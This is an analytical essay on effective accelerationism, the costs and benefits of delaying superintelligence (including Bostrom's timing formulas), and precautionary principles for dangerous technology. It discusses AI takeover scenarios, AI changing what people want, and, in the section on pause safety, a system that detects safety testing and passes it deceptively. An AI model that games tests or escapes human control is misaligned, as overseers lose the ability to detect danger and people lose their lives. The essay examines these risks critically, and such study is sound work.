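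But the formula can't be used to compare one future with another. A heap of coal would release a great deal of heat if it burned, yet it can lie in a cellar for a century because nothing sets it alight. England used relations of this kind to calculate the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. He also proposed that particles under a steady external drive may settle into arrangements unusually good at absorbing energy from it, because the changes that released the most heat are the hardest to undo. This is a serious hypothesis about how lifelike order might begin, and it depends on the particles and the conditions. It doesn't establish that whatever dissipates the most energy will prevail, and molecules are very different from stock markets.

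Premise (3) also conflates intelligence with the release of heat, though the two often don't go together. A forest fire releases in a day energy that the trees stored over decades. If faster dissipation were the aim, a civilization that burned all its fuel in a week would do better than one that saved some to build telescopes. Verdon could reply that the second civilization might reach other stars and dissipate far more in the end. Perhaps it would, but nothing in the formula gives long-run dissipation more weight than immediate dissipation.

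The step from (4) to (5) would fail even if the physics were correct, because it infers a value from facts, as Land's case for the will-to-think does. A commenter on the original post illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor's account of the nutrient cycle may be accurate, but it doesn't justify letting her die.

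A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, reports the usual answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But the doctor who cures the patient isn't fighting the universe. He uses electricity, warms the room and obeys the second law of thermodynamics just as fully as the doctor who sends her home untreated. A government that closes a data centre obeys it too. Every possible action is consistent with the law, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

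A better answer is Verdon's view, quoted by a defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, that a world with less consciousness has less value than one with more. This supplies the missing premise about what is good, and many people would accept it. It also makes the physics nearly irrelevant, because thermodynamics is about heat, not consciousness. To connect the two, the *Notes* assert that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Verdon and Bayeslord give no evidence for this, and it is hard to see why a conscious machine should beat an unconscious one with the same abilities.

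### Variance

The *Notes* also contain an argument that does not depend on a cosmic purpose. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of a population leave 1 descendant each and the other half leave 1.2, for an average of 1.1. If offspring resemble their parents, the next generation's average is about 1.11. If the two halves leave 0.6 and 1.6 instead, the first average is still 1.1, but the next generation's is about 1.33.

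Verdon applies this to companies, cultures and AI models. He argues that regulators prefer uniformity because it makes things easier to control, but that it also removes the differences that lead to improvement. He told Andreessen that the pandemic illustrated this, since American states tried different policies and could compare the results, while China committed to a single policy.

This is a good argument for letting people experiment with most things. But in Fisher's theorem the average rises because the less fit leave fewer descendants, and the population has to survive their failures. When a restaurant poisons its customers, it closes, and other restaurants learn from it. If a laboratory released an engineered plague, people everywhere would suffer, and in the worst case nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Verdon grants that more variance brings a larger downside as well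 as a larger upside, but he treats the two as if they could be averaged, which works only while the failures stay small and separate.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) makes an economic argument, with little appeal to physics, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October of that year. He starts from the claim that "everything good is downstream of growth" and recognizes only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Without growth, he thinks, people end up fighting over what there is.

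He then discusses how a society should choose its technologies. Like Land, he treats prices as pooled knowledge, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and concludes that no central office could run an economy. He calls the market a "discovery machine" because profit rewards entrepreneurs who find out what people want. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

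The first part of this argument is largely right. In 1800 about four in ten children died before age five, and now about one in twenty-five does, a fall that would have been impossible without growth and invention. But Andreessen's examples support technology better than markets. He credits the Green Revolution with ending starvation, but governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the plant breeding behind it.

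Nordhaus's estimate also covers only how the gains are divided, and leaves out harm to people who neither bought nor sold. He won his Nobel prize for work on climate change and has long argued for a carbon tax because the price of fuel leaves out the damage done by burning it. O'Neill and colleagues make a related complaint in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where they say their main worry about e/acc is its blind faith in markets to guide technology. They object that it would manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. The system's failure to price harm to outsiders is an argument against it, though its age is not. Hayek's point doesn't answer this argument, because a fire inspector can know that a locked exit is dangerous without knowing what the shop should charge for shoes.

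Andreessen wants the feedback loop between intelligence and energy to drive both "to infinity." He would first raise everybody to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, including factories and transport. Eight billion people using a thousand times as much would need 80,000 trillion watts, about two-thirds of the power that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, even if it came from the nuclear reactors he recommends, and the planet would warm by roughly thirty degrees Celsius. He does expect people to settle other planets, and a manifesto isn't an engineering plan, but energy use on Earth has a limit, and the increase he proposes would reach it.

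Andreessen also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management", central planning, monopolies, cartels and the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". He treats most of these ideas as parts of a sixty-year campaign to demoralize people about technology. Some activists have been hostile to technology itself, but engineers also practise risk management when they load-test a bridge, as does his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, when it warns investors below the manifesto that they could lose everything they put in. His more serious charge, that any delay to AI will cause deaths, doesn't depend on grouping his opponents together.

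Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "rubbish" and a mere rebranding of neoliberal optimism about markets. That description is mostly accurate for the manifesto, whose economics would be familiar to readers of Hayek or Milton Friedman. It fits Verdon less well, because he wants consciousness to leave the human body, a goal few neoliberals shared.

### Three views of one machine

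Andreessen's manifesto lists Land as one of its "patron saints". The list also includes Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, but it extends to the philosopher Neven Sesardic, the economist Paul Collier, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, so Land's inclusion is weak evidence of his influence on the manifesto. Andreessen's debt to Land is clearer in the main text, where he credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine".

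Land's picture of technology has long overlapped with Silicon Valley's. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* notes that his 1990s forecast of flat networks resembled what appeared in any issue of Wired at the time. He expected different consequences, however.

Andreessen knew this when he borrowed the term, so he did not simply misread Land. In the March 2023 conversation he summarized Land's theory fairly, including the claim that the machine has enslaved mankind, though he wasn't sure Land would still say so. Seven months later he wrote that the same machine "serves us."

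The three men therefore disagree about who benefits. Andreessen thinks human beings do, and he would like there to be 50 billion of them. Land thinks intelligence itself benefits, and that people matter only as long as the process needs them. *Make Yourself Human Again*, a November 2023 Palladium essay by a writer whom Land once called a monkey socialist, describes people's status as "depreciating capital stock". Verdon thinks civilization benefits, whatever its members are made of.

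Verdon's view on whether humans survive is also the hardest to determine. He and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The defender who quoted Verdon on consciousness thinks it a smear to infer that he would accept a murderous AI. Perhaps it is, but his stated value doesn't rule out accepting one, because replacing eight billion people with ten billion conscious machines would increase the amount of consciousness in the world.

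Many of his followers have more modest aims. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* says that most of them simply like new technology, think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Palladium complains that the movement as a whole avoids the question of extinction, whereas Land confronts it and welcomes the prospect.

Andreessen writes that people will always be "the masters of technology". He means that each person directs a small part of the economy by buying and building, not that somebody directs all of it. Verdon likewise prefers many local controllers to one central one. Land told Sobchak in October 2025, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." Amjad Masad, an ally of Andreessen who runs the programming company Replit, came close to agreeing with Land in the 2023 conversation. He said that AI is inherently uncontrollable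 and that neural networks work because nobody wrote their weights by hand. This delighted him because he was thinking of companies and governments that want to lock their models down. But if a company can't control the model it trained, its customers probably can't either.

Andreessen gives government a modest role. He wants strong liberal democracies, and he expects markets to pay for defence, basic research and help for the vulnerable. The *Notes* mention, as a side interest, small "network states" that would compete for members and money until the best forms of government emerged. Land goes much further in Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, where he describes capitalism as in some sense "a failure of human society". It began, he says, because the city-states of northern Italy couldn't agree on anything, so an engineer whose invention one city refused could sell it to another.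 On this account, a government that worked too well would have prevented capitalism.

### Why the machine would go on serving people

One reason Andreessen has to think that machines will keep working for people once they are smarter than people is that technology has mostly been good for humans for three hundred years. He expects that to continue. The doomers and extinctionists whom Palladium's writer has questioned reply that humans benefited because they had a monopoly on intelligence, which AI would end. Horses similarly benefited from better roads and carriages until engines replaced them.

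Andreessen's other reason for expecting plenty of jobs in a free market, whatever machines can do, is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on the law. But she hires him because her own hours are scarce. If she could run a copy of herself for ten cents an hour, the theorem would still be true and the secretary might still have a job, but she wouldn't pay him more than ten cents an hour.

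Andreessen can answer that ten cents would buy a lot, since he expects every physical good to become as cheap as a pencil. Many goods might become that cheap, but the supply of land and energy is harder to increase, and the secretary would have to compete for them with machines that could use them more profitably. He would be safe if he owned some of the machines, or if the state shared out their earnings. Andreessen rejects the most obvious way of sharing them, a universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state."

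That leaves ownership, where Land's theory is useful to people who dislike his conclusions. He told Lê that property in the ordinary sense is only a permission, which lasts as long as some stronger power chooses to enforce it. Shares in an AI company are property of this kind, so they would protect the secretary only while courts and police could make the machines hand over the money. Andreessen's abundance therefore depends on human institutions staying stronger than the machines. Land expects that they won't, and the manifesto contains no argument on that point.

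### What Land makes of his readers

Neither Sobchak nor The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) quotes Land on e/acc by name, but his attitude to other unlikely allies suggests how he would regard it. Some American communists want to speed capitalism up until it abolishes human labour, and Land told Lê that anyone who recommends acceleration can count him as a brother, wherever they think it leads. By that rule Andreessen is a brother too, and his expectation that technology will serve him would matter only if he changed his mind and tried to stop acceleration.

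Land doesn't share the optimism, though. He told Sobchak that the present acceleration "isn't progress" and described it as "a kind of entropy with speed attached." He was talking mainly about politics and culture disintegrating, but Verdon sees producing entropy as a sign that civilization is going the right way.

### The leaders in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen has kept to his position. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), a podcast from August 2025, he discussed e/acc's roots in thermodynamics, argued that AI is best understood as code, and likened worries about AI to the debates over nuclear power. Calling AI "code" is reassuring because people write code and can rewrite it. But as Masad had pointed out to him two years earlier, the word describes the program that runs a neural network much better than it describes the billions of numbers the network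 has learned.

On 1 January 2026 his firm also reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation from October 2023. In October 2025 the firm's show spent part of an episode, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), discussing who Nick Land is. The New Yorker reports that Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher".

Verdon's current views are harder to establish. He defended e/acc at length in February 2024 in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024), saying that people who predict an AI catastrophe are taking humanity in the worst possible direction. In an undated interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, he presented the movement as a cultural remedy for dystopian science fiction and campaigns against growth.

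Land went to San Francisco in early 2026 for his first public appearance in the United States in ten years. A hedge fund's founder had paid for his flight, and Land particularly liked the fund's chief data officer, who was working hard to replace himself with AI. The New Yorker describes a party in Land's honour at a mansion, where about a hundred people came to hear him. The musician Grimes asked him whether anyone could turn the machines towards human ends or whether AI would just eat the universe, and said she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful."

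Andreessen judges whether a technology serves people by whether they willingly pay for it. Land expects machines to be able to change what people want, and such a machine would easily pass this test whether or not it served them.

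## What delay costs and what it might save

Andreessen's most serious charge against people who want AI slowed is that they are letting others die. Fortune (2023) picked out the line in his manifesto that describes deaths AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". The argument behind it is short:

1. Tens of millions of people die each year of causes that better technology could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would deliver that technology sooner.
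3. So anyone who slows AI down postpones the cures, and people die in the meantime.
4. So slowing AI kills people.

Premise (1) is hard to dispute. Statistics Times projects 63.6 million deaths in 2026, or about 174,000 a day, most of them from diseases that become common with age. "Murder" is too strong a word, because a drug regulator who insists on a trial also postpones a cure, and few people would call her a murderer. But the deaths still count against delay, whether or not anyone is to blame for them.

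The argument counts only the deaths that delay would cause. A reply to Andreessen, also in Fortune (2023), raised the question of the lives that AI could end. People who think a superintelligence might kill everyone want to save lives too, so the dispute is partly about how many lives delay would save or lose.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose developers could build a superintelligence this year, with a chance p that it kills everybody. If they wait d years, safety research lowers that chance to q, but a fraction m of the population dies each year. To make the case for speed as strong as possible, suppose also that success would end ordinary death immediately and that only people alive now count.

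If the developers go ahead, each person survives with probability 1 − p. If they wait, a person must first live through the delay, with probability (1 − m)^d, and then through the launch, with probability 1 − q. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − q)(1 − m)^d > 1 − p

The United Nations (2024) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion, and roughly 63 million people die each year, so m is about 0.77 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below 9.3 per cent, and a ten-year delay only if it brings the risk below 2.8 per cent. The risk must therefore fall by roughly 0.7 of a percentage point for each year of delay. A fourteen-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe, because more than a tenth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

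Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on p, the initial risk. If p is 2 per cent, a one-year delay has to lower the risk to about 1.2 per cent to be worthwhile, and a three-year delay is too long. If p is 50 per cent, a ten-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk below 46 per cent.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile for her if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to below about 9.4 per cent. For someone in his late eighties, whose chance of dying within a year is around 10 per cent, a one-year delay would break even only if it removed the risk altogether. Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger for the very old than for the young.

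### If AI delivers less, or delivers it later

It is very generous to assume that success would end death at once. Suppose instead that AI would prevent only a fraction f of ordinary deaths. The death rate after a successful launch would then be (1 − f)m. Waiting is better if it leaves more people alive at the end of the delay, once they have also faced the risk of the launch:

(1 − q)(1 − m)^d > (1 − p)(1 − (1 − f)m)^d

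If AI would prevent all deaths, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut a 10 per cent risk of extinction to below 2.8 per cent. If AI would prevent half of them, the risk would only have to fall below 6.4 per cent, and if it would prevent a tenth, below 9.3 per cent. The threshold rises because a delay loses fewer lives when AI would save fewer, while extinction would be just as bad.

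If cures always come fifteen years after the launch of superintelligence, a year's delay still postpones them by a year, and the original break-even point doesn't move. But people could use a pause to build hospitals and drug factories, which take years to complete. If a ten-year delay to superintelligence postponed its medical benefits by only three years, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to below 7.9 per cent. Slow cures also change who has a reason to hurry. A man of 85 who will die before they arrive gains nothing from an early launch and could lose his last few years to it.

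### People who don't exist yet

The comparison so far leaves out everyone not yet born. Our World in Data (2023) gives 132 million births for 2025 alone, and extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a far more extravagant argument for speed than Andreessen's. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. On these assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness might conclude that nothing matters more than developing technology faster.

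Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a ten-year delay wastes a hundred-millionth of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

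This conclusion depends on counting the happiness of people who may never exist, and many people don't accept that they have a duty to create happy people. Bostrom points out that the argument still works with some weaker assumptions, such as that possible people are only one part of what matters, because the numbers are so large.

A bigger difficulty is that waiting can expose humanity to other dangers. Suppose nuclear war and engineered diseases together have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, and a superintelligence could prevent both. Ten years of waiting would then add about one percentage point of extinction risk, so the delay would lower the overall risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. This threshold is far higher than a millionth of a percentage point, but still lower than the one for people now alive.

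### Bostrom's timing model

In 2003 Bostrom also considered people who care only about those already living. He said they would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, but he didn't calculate the balance. Bostrom (2026) does that calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He deliberately leaves out future generations and asks which launch date would give existing people the best prospects. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," and compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise kill him.

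In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their death rate permanently becomes that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the risk of failure. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

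He then lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction g each year. Writing r for −ln(1 − g), the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after it, 1/1,400. A negative answer means launching at once. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years for one that starts at 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, he would launch immediately. An early launch is best when safety research progresses very quickly or very slowly, because fast progress soon makes AI safe and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

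Bostrom tests many variations. In his basic model, the best choice is to launch at once even if the risk is 50 per cent and never falls, but if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the best choice at that risk is never to launch. He also supposes that researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for a few months, 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best choice in this version, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to pause for a few months to a few years just before deployment.

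The short delays in the basic model depend heavily on m₀, the yearly risk of death. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which he gives as 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He gets the higher rate by converting 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk. The 40 years is reasonable, since Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives a life expectancy of 73.8 years and a median age of 31.1 for 2026. But most people die late in life, so a constant risk overstates the number of deaths in the near term. At his rate, 22 per cent of people would die during a ten-year delay, compared with about 7 per cent at the current death rate.

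Putting 0.77 per cent into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay for a 20 per cent risk from eight months to about eleven years. For a 10 per cent risk, the best delay rises from zero to about four and a half years. These figures are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But the figures do show that a person could accept Bostrom's aims and most of his assumptions and still want to wait several years.

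A little concern for future generations has a similar effect. A reader commenting on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the 20 per cent case, the delay again became about eleven years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,008 years. The same reader pointed out that one delay Bostrom gave as 14.3 years should have been 31.4, which matches the formula.

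### Whether waiting would make AI safer

Nobody can measure p or q, because no superintelligence has existed and so there is no record of how often one kills everybody. The figures people put into these formulas are guesses. People who agree about the present risk can also disagree about how much a delay would reduce it.

A delay might not reduce the risk. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early, so that people lose patience with pauses before one would be useful. It could push research towards less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving while developers stopped training large systems, and AI would then advance suddenly once the pause ended.

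One of his critics replied that most of these describe failed pauses. That is fair, but supporters of a pause have to allow for the chance that it will fail. Suppose a ten-year pause is equally likely to reduce a 10 per cent risk to 1 per cent or to raise it to 15 per cent. The average is 8 per cent. If only living people count, that is too high to justify the pause, because the risk would have to fall below 2.8 per cent. If future generations count as they do in *Astronomical Waste*, the pause is easily worthwhile, provided it doesn't add much risk from other causes.

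Bostrom's preferred late pause depends on a dangerous system looking dangerous when researchers test it. In one of his models, the chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five. A real system that could tell when researchers were testing it might pass even more often.

### Who may take the gamble

In the surgery analogy, the patient decides for himself, and nobody else dies if the operation fails. A failed superintelligence would also kill people who had opposed building it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*), who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He expects that most people would reject a chance of living to 1,000 if it carried even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He thinks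 developers should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand unanimity.

Bostrom told a commenter with a similar complaint that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is true, but the analysis doesn't settle who should choose. Supporters of speed could add that people who die during a pause never consented to it. But most people think it is worse to put someone in danger without permission than to fail to rescue them. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if what she learned would save someone else.

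Another commenter pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, yet it would at least leave some people to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and he writes in his paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström is unimpressed by such disclaimers because he fears politicians and AI executives will take the conclusions literally.

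The models also include no outcome worse than death. A third commenter argued that if the powerful made AI obey only them, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. Some people would consider that worse than death, so the acceptable risk would be lower for them.

### What narrower AI could do

In premise (2) of his argument, Andreessen treats AI as one thing. The question in the Fortune reply was whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI down in science and medicine. Many people who fear superintelligence don't. They are happy for researchers to use programs that predict the shapes of proteins or look for tumours in scans, because such programs can be very useful without being able to take control.

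If narrower systems can provide much of the medical benefit, fewer lives are lost by delaying superintelligence. If they halved the death rate throughout a ten-year delay, the delay would have to reduce a 10 per cent risk to below 6.5 per cent to be worthwhile, rather than to below 2.8 per cent. Superintelligence would also have fewer deaths left to prevent, which would further reduce the loss from waiting.

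Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, and one commenter found the omission odd because the paper examines so many rates of safety progress.

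He doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But in his model the death rate falls on the day a superintelligence is launched, even though its treatments would face the same obstacles. A superintelligence might predict the results of trials well enough to make many of them unnecessary, but doctors and patients would first need good evidence that its predictions were right.

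## Rules for dangerous technology

Bostrom's formulas depend on a guess about the chance of disaster. Philosophers and lawyers have looked for rules that people could follow without making that guess. They developed most of these rules for chemicals, crops and power stations, long before governments took an interest in superintelligence.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

The German-Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument for caution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Its opening, which Theis (2019) compares to a drumbeat in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, describes a Prometheus finally unbound. Jonas writes that science gives this Prometheus unheard-of powers, that the economy gives him a restless drive, and that he needs an ethics to hold him back. Land's loop has the same two parts, technology and commerce. Jonas wants people to restrain themselves, unlike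 the Prometheus of the myth, who was chained by Zeus.

His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In the past, people's actions mostly affected those who lived nearby and at the same time, and ethics dealt with such cases.
2. Technology now lets people affect the whole planet and distant generations.
3. Their ability to foresee the results has not grown as fast as their power to cause them.
4. Nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity.
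5. So where a mistake could destroy humanity, people should give the worse forecast more weight than the better one.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) claimed that recent inventions had changed the basis of ethics. Refrigerators are a good example of how a technology's harms can go unnoticed for decades. In the late 1920s, chemists chose chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because these gases neither burn nor poison anyone. Other chemists did not work out until 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer.

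Premise (4) is the controversial one. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes his rule that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He allows desperate gambles to escape something even worse, but not to improve a life that is already bearable. Bostrom's comparison with a dying heart patient would not have persuaded him, because every person dies but humanity carries on, so humanity is not like a patient who needs surgery. But the people now living will still die, and someone who cares only about them has no reason to accept (4).

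Jonas also called his method for finding out what is at risk the "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, summarizes it as the idea that we recognize what matters when we see that we might lose it. A woman may never think about her tap water until town officials tell her to boil it. Distant disasters don't frighten anyone this way, so Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine them in detail and let themselves be moved.

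The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection, from the philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm, that anyone who regularly discounts good news will end up with false beliefs about the world and may do more harm as a result. The usual reply separates beliefs from actions. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody burns the toast is working properly, and people can check the kitchen without believing that the house is on fire. If ignoring a real fire is 1,000 times as bad as checking, it makes sense to check whenever the chance of fire is above one in a thousand.

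Jonas needs more than this, because for him no benefit could outweigh the loss of humanity. Taken literally, his rule would let a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction decide any question. People can also imagine extinction following from either choice. For example, a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, but it might also stop a plague that otherwise would.

Critics have also called Jonas an eco-authoritarian, because he suggested that it might take a tyranny, and even a noble lie, to halt an ecological crisis. On a sympathetic reading, he wrote these passages to scare people into changing while they still had a choice. But a noble lie fits poorly with his view that fear is valuable because it helps people see what is true.

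### Weak and strong precaution

West Germany based its environmental policy on precaution in the mid-1970s, and the idea then spread through international law. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, found it in at least fourteen international documents. Its supporters often cite asbestos. Governments let people breathe the dust for decades because nobody had conclusively linked it to lung disease, and by the time scientists did, it was too late for many workers.

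Governments agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not prescribe any particular measure.

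A stronger version came from 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and left out the condition that measures should be cost-effective. They also wanted the proponent of an activity to "bear the burden of proof".

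Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and two animal studies suggest that it damages kidneys while three find no damage. Under the Rio rule, a regulator could order the factory to install cheap ventilation, and the owner couldn't object that the evidence was mixed. Under the Wingspread rule, the owner would have to show that the solvent was safe before using it.

There are also versions in between. Sunstein describes a scale by another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, that starts from the Rio idea. The next version adds a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. A stricter one requires the best available protective technology, and the strictest prohibits the activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

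Sunstein considers the weak version sensible but obvious, since people buy smoke detectors without proof that there will be a fire. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks it still matters, because companies have often cited missing proof to fend off regulation. A cost-benefit analysis that needs exact probabilities can also hold off regulation when those probabilities are unknown. Sunstein himself mentions a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

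### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he says "leads in no direction at all". If a regulator must forbid whatever might do harm, she must forbid a new drug that might have dangerous side effects. But the same rule also forbids banning the drug, because patients could die without it. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the rule forbids them all.

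His other examples show how common this is. Asbestos is dangerous, but so are some of its substitutes. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water might make the local supply so expensive that people dig their own wells, which can contain more arsenic than the water they replaced.

Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a benefit. They also tend to think nature is benign, so they notice the dangers of a new pesticide more readily than those of the insects it kills.

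Noah Sachs, a law professor, disagrees. His paper *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* argues that shifting the burden of proof makes companies research their products before harm occurs, but doesn't require them to eliminate all risk. Drug regulation already works this way. The manufacturer pays for the trials, and the regulator may approve a drug with known side effects if it helps enough people. Read this way, the strong principle avoids paralysis, but it settles only who must supply the evidence, and the regulator still has to weigh harms against benefits.

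A more common reply is to limit the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions mention serious danger and calls Sunstein's target a straw man, but the Wingspread statement has no such limit. Sunstein has since accepted narrower principles of his own. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later.

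Suppose a dam would bring in 30 million, with a 10 per cent chance of wiping out a species whose loss people value at 100 million. Building it now is worth 30 − 10 = 20 million on average. Waiting a year for a survey costs 5 million, but the builders can then cancel if they find the species. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22 million on average, so they should wait, even though building now would also be worthwhile. If they could repair the damage for 10 million, building now would be worth 29 million and the survey would be a waste of money.

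The philosopher Stephen Gardiner approaches catastrophes with a rule that economists call maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He imagines one choice that leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another that leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Somebody who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to risk a bullet for an extra $50. Gardiner recommends maximin only when nobody can estimate the odds, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is realistic, and people care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees.

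Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies this to AI. He agrees that people may have no basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe, but he thinks that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. If so, Gardiner's last condition is not met. A pause of a few years comes closer to meeting it than a permanent ban, because a pause postpones most of those gains instead of giving them up.

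Limiting the principle to catastrophes also doesn't resolve cases where either choice could lead to one. A country that refuses nuclear power for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal and add to climate change. Sunstein's original objection applies to this choice just as it did to the drug.

### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More wanted to replace the precautionary principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he drew on a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The revised version (2005) starts from the freedom to innovate, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it, and lists ten component principles.

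Several of Max More's proposals would improve almost any regulator's work. He wants officials to count the benefits lost when a technology is banned, treat natural and man-made risks alike, and set a date to reconsider each decision. Where a technology has mixed effects, he would rather compensate for the harm and repair it than ban the technology. His boldest claim is that consistent precaution would have left the world without clean water, electricity or X-rays.

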